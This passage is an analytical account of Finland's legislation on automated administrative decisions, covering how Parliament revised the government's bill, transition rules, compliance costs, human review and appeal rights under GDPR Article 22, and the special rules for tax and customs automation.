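The government had proposed a longer and more technical chapter, built around an "automated operating process" that "produced" decisions. The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) objected that in legal language "produce" usually refers to services, whereas authorities make decisions under the law. The draft required documentation without defining its content, and the explanatory notes relied on an "audit trail principle" without explaining it properly. The Committee made clearer drafting a constitutional condition because unclear duties make it hard to hold the right official accountable and can weaken officials' own legal protection.

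In the same opinion, the Committee criticised the proposed rules on testing, quality control and external evaluation as too detailed. It wanted them to set out the essential principles instead, partly to reduce the administrative burden. The Administration Committee therefore had to make the text both more precise and less detailed.

It replaced the terminology throughout and cut the list of matters the documentation must cover from nine to three, though the Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) added in its report that the original nine were still among the things to describe. It also dropped the requirement for version numbers, the compulsory quality control plan and the rule that one official must present the deployment decision to another. It removed a section on protecting processing rules against unauthorised changes because the Act already had general provisions on information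 security, access rights and logs.

The explicit duty to test was also dropped. Authorities must still make sure that a procedure matches its documentation, but they may decide how. This change removed the need for a clause in the bill that would have let private contractors help with testing and with repairing technical faults, and would have made the people doing that work criminally accountable like officials. The Administration Committee considered a contractor's test report comparable to an expert opinion. The report does not bind the authority, which must make the final assessment itself, so hiring a tester transfers no public task. The result is consistent, but it relies more on the official who reads the report, who may not have the skill to question it.

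There are good arguments for the lighter version. Authorities run very different procedures, testing methods change, and a long checklist can encourage people to fill in documents instead of looking for faults. Dropping the version numbers did little harm, since the authority must still be able to show which rules it applied.

The proposed duty to test was worth keeping. The Administration Committee itself noted several cases in which overseers of legality had traced poor quality or delays to systems that authorities had introduced before they were finished. The government had found that the proposed testing rules largely matched what agencies already did, so removing them cannot have saved much work. An authority could hardly check a complicated procedure without testing it, and an express duty would have made a failure to test easier to prove.

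Parliament also removed the chapter's only routine external check. Under the bill, authorities would have sent each deployment decision within seven days to the Information Management Board, which works in connection with the Ministry of Finance. The board would have chosen which decisions to evaluate, and could have inspected the underlying documents, pointed out serious defects and set a deadline for the authority to report what it had done about them. The Administration Committee considered this evaluation unnecessary after the other changes, as the board could still issue recommendations under its general duty to promote compliance. Removing the check saved very little, since the government expected the board's new tasks to require one additional person-year, and it left authorities largely to check themselves before launch.

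### The transition

Experts told the Administration Committee that the proposed 12-month transition was too short. The Committee extended it to 18 months, even though it had lightened the duties. Authorities already running automated procedures on 1 May 2023 had until 1 November 2024 to approve the documentation and make a deployment decision, without which they could not lawfully continue. The duties to check, monitor and publish did not apply to these procedures until the transition ended.

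If an authority introduced a procedure before the Act, the deployment decision must state this and include the date of introduction, if the authority knows it. The last condition suggests Parliament expected that some authorities would not know when their automation began.

The Act did not require authorities to report that they had met the deadline. Since the board no longer receives the deployment decisions, the chapter does not provide for a central list of them. Anyone who wants to check compliance has to go through the authorities' websites, where a missing decision could mean that the authority broke the law or that it automates nothing.

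### Costs and savings

The government estimated that adapting existing procedures would cost state agencies €10–12 million in 2023 and 2024, and maintaining them about €6 million more a year. The agencies provided these figures, which were based on the heavier version of the chapter, and warned that they had not had time to examine every process. The Tax Administration expected to spend €1.28 million in the first year and €560,000 a year after that, or about four cents for each of its 14.5 million automated decisions. The State Treasury expected its annual costs to reach about €2.8 million, five times the Tax Administration's. This gap suggests that the agencies were not all counting the same things.

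Kela put the cost of complying with the chapter at about €300,000 at the start and €100,000 a year for maintenance, and estimated that automation saved it €7.2 million in operating costs on student benefit decisions alone. The Tax Administration would have needed around 2,000 more person-years annually to do its automated work by hand. Even if the cost estimates were much too low, complying was far cheaper than giving up automation.

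The government found no automated decisions in municipalities or in public health and social care, so it expected no direct costs there. It thought municipalities might later automate decisions on early childhood education, school admission and customer fees. Municipalities could share documentation and templates for deployment decisions, which would help small ones with few cases, but each would remain responsible for its own procedure.

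Savings from new projects are harder to predict than savings from systems that have run for years. Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026) reported in June that the Ministry of Finance expected an AI-based reform to raise public-sector productivity by at least 20 per cent. Teemu Roos, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki, doubted the calculation and said that studies typically find gains of only a few per cent. Most of these studies concern private companies, but he saw no reason why the public sector should differ much.

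A policy study of automated systems in Norway, Finland and Sweden by the think tank Demos Helsinki gives some reasons for caution and makes thirteen recommendations. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, summarised it in November for the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a social democratic think tank that coordinated the Finnish part of the European project behind the study. The researchers assessed decision-making at 11 Nordic authorities, then studied three more closely through interviews and documents. This method is suited to finding out how work changes, but three cases without a comparison group cannot show how much money automation saves in general.

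The Finnish case was the immigration service, Migri, which has expanded automated decision-making since 2016 and now uses it for eight types of residence permit. Migri was not in the government's 2022 inventory of agencies making automated decisions, so its earlier automation probably consisted mostly of assisted decisions. It has automated routine decisions, but its staff now spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality assurance and testing. Chapter 6a requires some of this work, and an estimate of savings that counts only the applications officials no longer open will leave it out.

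In Norway, the welfare agency Nav has automated decisions on sickness benefit since 2018. Before that, one employee might handle more than a hundred cases a day. The number has since fallen below ten because the system handles the easy cases and leaves staff the slow ones. A manager who used the old daily average to calculate how many jobs automation would replace would therefore cut far too many. Savings do not come quickly, and Finér reports that higher productivity requires long-term investment in information systems and staff skills.

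## Contesting and supervising automated decisions

Most people will never read a deployment decision and will learn from the decision they receive that their case was decided automatically. Section 53g of the Administrative Procedure Act, as Parliament (Eduskunta) adopted it, requires the authority to state in that decision that it decided the matter automatically and where the deployment decision is available. The decision must also include everything else required in a Finnish administrative decision, including reasons and instructions for seeking review.

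An ordinary decision includes the name of a person who can give further information. An automated decision must include contact details but need not name a person, because the authority often cannot say in advance who that would be. The government expected authorities to direct questions to someone who knows both the subject and the procedure. The same reform lets authorities use chatbots for advice, so a chatbot may answer first. The chatbot is not allowed to make decisions, and the authority must check its content beforehand. The authority must also tell users that they are talking to a machine, and let them reach a person and save the conversation.

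Some matters end without a written decision, for example when an authority enters a change in the population register exactly as the person reported it. The authority must give the party the same information in another way, together with the data behind the automated decision, by the time it finishes handling the matter. This requirement goes further than the GDPR, which does not require authorities to volunteer the data used in each case. It also protects companies, and it lets people spot a wrong figure in a decision they had no reason to question.

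The Constitutional Law Committee (Grundlagsutskottet) stressed that informing people after the decision is not enough. A notice that comes with the decision is too late for them to influence it. Under the GDPR, an authority must give people clear information when it starts collecting their data, for instance when they begin to fill in an application that a computer will decide. This duty applies directly, so Finland did not need to enact it again, but the Committee thought the bill's explanatory notes had left the position unclear and suggested considering a reference to the GDPR in the Act.

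The Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) decided against one because it thought such references suit a general act poorly. It added that an authority cannot always know at first how a case will be decided, since a technical or legal complication may send it to an official. It still considered it necessary to tell people at the start that a computer may decide the matter and how they can bring it before a person. A few sentences at the top of an online form would be enough. However, this statement is in the Committee's report, and section 53g itself requires nothing before the decision.

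### Review by a person

Under section 53f, an authority may automate a decision about an individual only if that person can have the whole decision reviewed free of charge. The review must be done by the authority that made the decision or by another authority belonging to the same data controller, the body that determines why and how personal data are processed. In a municipality, for example, a board can review an official's decision. Section 53e prohibits automating the review.

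Administrative review is the standard route, but equivalent procedures in special legislation also count, such as the review of tax assessments and Kela's reconsideration of sickness insurance decisions under appeal. An appeal straight to a court does not count, because the court is not the data controller. The general procedure for correcting errors does not count either, because it covers only certain kinds of mistake.

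The condition does not apply if the automated decision grants a party's request and the request does not concern another party. In the invented housing supplement example, suppose only tenants can receive the supplement under the act, from the month of application at the earliest. The authority has made a new deployment decision and now automates simple refusals as well as grants.

Anna applies in March, asks for the supplement from March and gets it. Section 53f does not require any review route for her decision.

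Elias also qualifies and applies in March, but he asks for payment from January. The system grants the supplement from March, so it refuses part of his request. The authority may automate this decision only if he can have any part of it reviewed, not just the starting date.

Daniel's application fails because a register lists him as the owner of his flat. He says he sold it in February and now rents it from the buyer. As with Elias, an official must examine Daniel's new evidence and have the power to change the result.

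The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) tells the public that they can seek administrative review of a negative automated decision, and that the authority will explain how.

Section 53f makes the availability of review a condition that the authority must meet before it automates decisions, but the right to review has to come from another provision. If no act provided for review of supplement decisions, the authority would have to have officials decide Elias's and Daniel's cases. If it automated them anyway, it would break the law, but Daniel still could not demand a review under section 53f. He would have to appeal to a court, if other legislation allowed it, or complain to an overseer of legality.

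Until the transition period ended on 1 November 2024, neither the review condition nor the ban on automated review applied to procedures already in use. Some people could therefore ask for a review of an automated decision and get another automated decision.

### Appealing to a court

If the review goes against Daniel, he can appeal to an administrative court. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 88/2022 vp*, the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) repeated its view that administrative review is in substance a first stage of appeal. The review cannot replace a court, because the Constitution guarantees everyone the right to have a decision on their rights and duties examined by a court or another independent judicial body.

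Review by an official also helps the courts. The Helsinki Administrative Court told Parliament in November 2022 (Hallinto-oikeus, *Asiantuntijalausunto*, 2022) that it can properly examine a decision only if the decision gives sufficient reasons and identifies the material behind it. In the court's view, automated decisions lacked these elements, so an official should always review the case before it reaches a judge. This overstates the problem, since the duty to give reasons also applies to automated decisions. But standard paragraphs chosen by a system are likely to contain little about the point in dispute, and a review by an official would address that point.

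The court also objected that section 53f protects only individuals. An error in an automated decision can harm a company in the same way. The court thought data protection had shaped the provision too much, and proposed extending the condition to anyone entitled to appeal, but Parliament kept the wording. A company may still have a right to review under other legislation, but an authority can automate a refusal even when the company has no such right. The court had the better argument, given how firmly the Constitutional Law Committee had insisted in 2019 that automation was more than a data protection matter.

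### Does a later review satisfy the GDPR?

Article 22(3) expressly guarantees human intervention, but only where the decision is based on a contract or consent. The Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) therefore concluded that it does not apply to the Finnish law, which uses the exception for national legislation in Article 22(2)(b). That exception gives lawmakers more freedom to choose the safeguards.

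The government nevertheless chose to follow the list of minimum safeguards in the GDPR's preamble, noting that the EU Court of Justice has given the preamble considerable weight. Administrative review provides the human intervention, the notice under section 53g informs the person, and the ordinary rules on hearings, reasons and appeals provide the remaining safeguards. The Administration Committee found these safeguards sufficient but acknowledged that only the EU Court can rule on the matter.

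Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, who supervises compliance with the GDPR, had doubted in May 2022 whether review met the requirement at all. By the time someone can ask for a person to process their data, the computer has already done so and made the decision. Maija Sakslin, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman who had found the Tax Administration's procedure unlawful in 2019, considered the doubt justified in her July 2022 statement on the draft tax and customs bill (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2022).

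The preamble's wording supports the government's position, because it also lists the rights to an explanation of the decision reached and to challenge it, and both presuppose that a decision exists. The practical objection is harder to answer. A reviewing authority can suspend enforcement of a decision, which helps someone facing a demand for money but does little for Daniel, who must pay his rent without the supplement while he waits for an official to read his file.

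### Who finds the errors?

Human review protects only people who request it. Legal scholar Riikka Koulu and postdoctoral researcher Terhi Esko studied all the statements that authorities and others submitted while the ministries were drafting the law. They examined whether respondents included the citizen's perspective and how they described people subject to automated decisions.

Researchers found that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent", according to the University of Helsinki. Respondents mostly discussed good administration and the benefits of automation from the authorities' perspective, and did not really expect citizens to understand the technology. The researchers thought the legislative process in effect aimed to keep existing procedures running, and they saw hardly any critical discussion of it.

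Koulu and Esko see a contradiction in relying on citizens to report the system's mistakes, because people who don't understand how a decision was made may not know when to challenge it. People also tend to assume that computers are correct and objective, which may make them slower to question a tax decision by an algorithm than one by an official. If fewer people complain as systems become more complicated, errors will stay hidden and the right to review will become much less effective.

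The study supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Consultation statements show what institutions considered, but not whether people complain less about automated decisions. Testing that would require comparing how often people seek review of automated and manual decisions in similar cases, and how often they succeed. The number of review requests alone would prove little, because a low number could mean either that the decisions are good or that people have given up.

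Being young does not guarantee that someone can use these remedies. Koulu points out that someone can be good with computers and still not know how authorities work. Daniel can probably fill in an online form easily, but to win his case he also has to realise that the register is wrong, that he may say so, and that a signed lease would prove the error.

### Tax and customs

The general rules would have stopped some of the Tax Administration's existing automation, such as automatic decisions on certain review requests. On 27 February 2023, four days after adopting the general law, Parliament passed separate rules for tax and customs, recorded in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 325/2022 vp*. These let the Tax Administration keep and expand its existing automation, and let Customs automate some reviews for the first time. The government planned for them to take effect on 1 January 2024.

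The Tax Administration may decide a review request automatically in three situations:

- The taxpayer makes a new claim or provides new evidence, and the Tax Administration grants the request.
- The Tax Administration annuls its decision because of the request and handles the matter again.
- It issues a supplementary tax decision in response to the request.

For example, if someone did not file a return and the Tax Administration estimated their income, they can ask for a review and attach the missing return. The system can then cancel the estimate and assess the tax again. The Constitutional Law Committee saw no problem in the last two situations, because the taxpayer receives a new decision and can seek review of it. Customs may automate a review only if it grants the request.

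The first situation caused more trouble because, under the government's explanatory notes, the system would use a secret risk assessment to decide which requests to grant, checking for features such as unusually large or small figures. The Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) objected that this would mean abandoning or heavily limiting case-by-case discretion, which the proposed section did not permit, and the government could not widen an exception through its notes. Parliament responded by writing the risk assessment into the legislation. The Tax Administration and Customs may now grant a request automatically if the assessment shows that it is manifestly well founded, even if the case would otherwise fail the general test of discretion. The statute's list of factors is open, covering unusual figures, inconsistencies and "other similar criteria".

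This departs from section 53e, but its main risk is to public revenue, since the taxpayer gets what they asked for. According to the notes, automation would in practice also require taxpayers to present their claims in a structured form that the system could read. The Committee also feared that they would cut their explanations and simplify their claims to fit it, in a procedure they must complete before they can go to court. Koulu's research group studies problems like this, where the design of an online service affects how people use their rights.

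Other exceptions allow automated decisions against individuals who have no right to a review. They include refusals to extend the deadline for a tax return or to suspend tax collection, and decisions on the rate at which tax is withheld from pay, which number in the millions each year. An incorrect withholding rate is less serious than an incorrect assessment, because withholding is an advance payment towards the final tax, but it can still leave a person short of money for months.

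The review condition does not apply to payment arrangements for tax debts, but an individual who asks for an arrangement online can demand at the same time that a computer not decide the matter. The Tax Administration may then automate the decision only if it grants the arrangement. This answers the Data Protection Ombudsman's objection about timing better than section 53f does, because the person can involve an official before any refusal. Parliament could have given applicants the same choice in the general law. That would have cost more, since some would have chosen an official as a precaution, but the system could still have issued all the favourable decisions.

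In her statement for the Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia), Sakslin accepted automated reviews that grant the taxpayer's request but criticised much of the rest of the draft. She warned that automating the review of an already automated decision could leave a taxpayer with no right to human involvement. She also thought the wording on penalties was loose enough to permit automation even where the authority had discretion. The adopted rules no longer contain the penalty provision, so automated penalties have to pass the general test.

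Sakslin lost on two other points. The draft's explanatory notes gave examples of when the Tax Administration could automatically refuse to suspend collection, such as when the taxpayer had already paid. She wanted the statute to list every such situation, but it lists none. She also opposed letting the Tax Administration impose small late-filing fees without first hearing the taxpayer. The adopted rules require the Tax Administration to offer a hearing for fees of up to €200 only if there is a special reason. The Constitutional Law Committee considered the sum relatively minor, but asked the Finance Committee to check the rule against the GDPR, which treats the right to express a view as a safeguard.

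The economic case for the exceptions was uneven. The draft estimated that the Tax Administration would permanently need 872 more person-years if it could not automate the matters covered. But having officials handle the refusals of deadline extensions, payment arrangements and suspensions would have taken only about two person-years, or €120,000 a year, too small a saving to be much of an argument. Sakslin asked for a breakdown by type of decision and insisted that saving staff costs cannot justify departing from the Constitution.

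### Correcting the rule as well as the decision

A successful review changes the decision for one person. If Daniel was refused because the register updates ownership two months late, other tenants will have received the same wrong refusal, and most may never ask for a review. The authority must act on errors it detects, but the Information Management Act does not expressly require the officials who handle reviews to report recurring problems to the person responsible for handling errors. A sensible authority would arrange for them to do so.

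A court hearing Daniel's appeal could go further than the register and find that section 53e did not allow the authority to automate this type of refusal. The judgment would formally settle only his case, but the authority could hardly keep using the same rule. The court could also ask the EU Court of Justice whether a review after the decision is a sufficient safeguard under Article 22.

The Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who oversee legality, can examine a whole procedure on their own initiative without an appeal, as in the Kela and Humppila inquiries. They can now ask for the approved processing rules, the quality checks and the names of those responsible, which were not guaranteed to be available in the earlier inquiries. The Data Protection Ombudsman can order an authority to change or stop processing that breaches the GDPR. Such an order can benefit people who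 never complained, but the power covers only personal data, so a company that receives a bad automated decision must seek another remedy.

The Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) wanted the government to monitor how the legislation works and revise it if necessary. Researchers at the University of Helsinki have set out to study how well authorities have adopted the legislation, in a joint project with Sweden. They note that Sweden's much shorter provision soon proved too simple.
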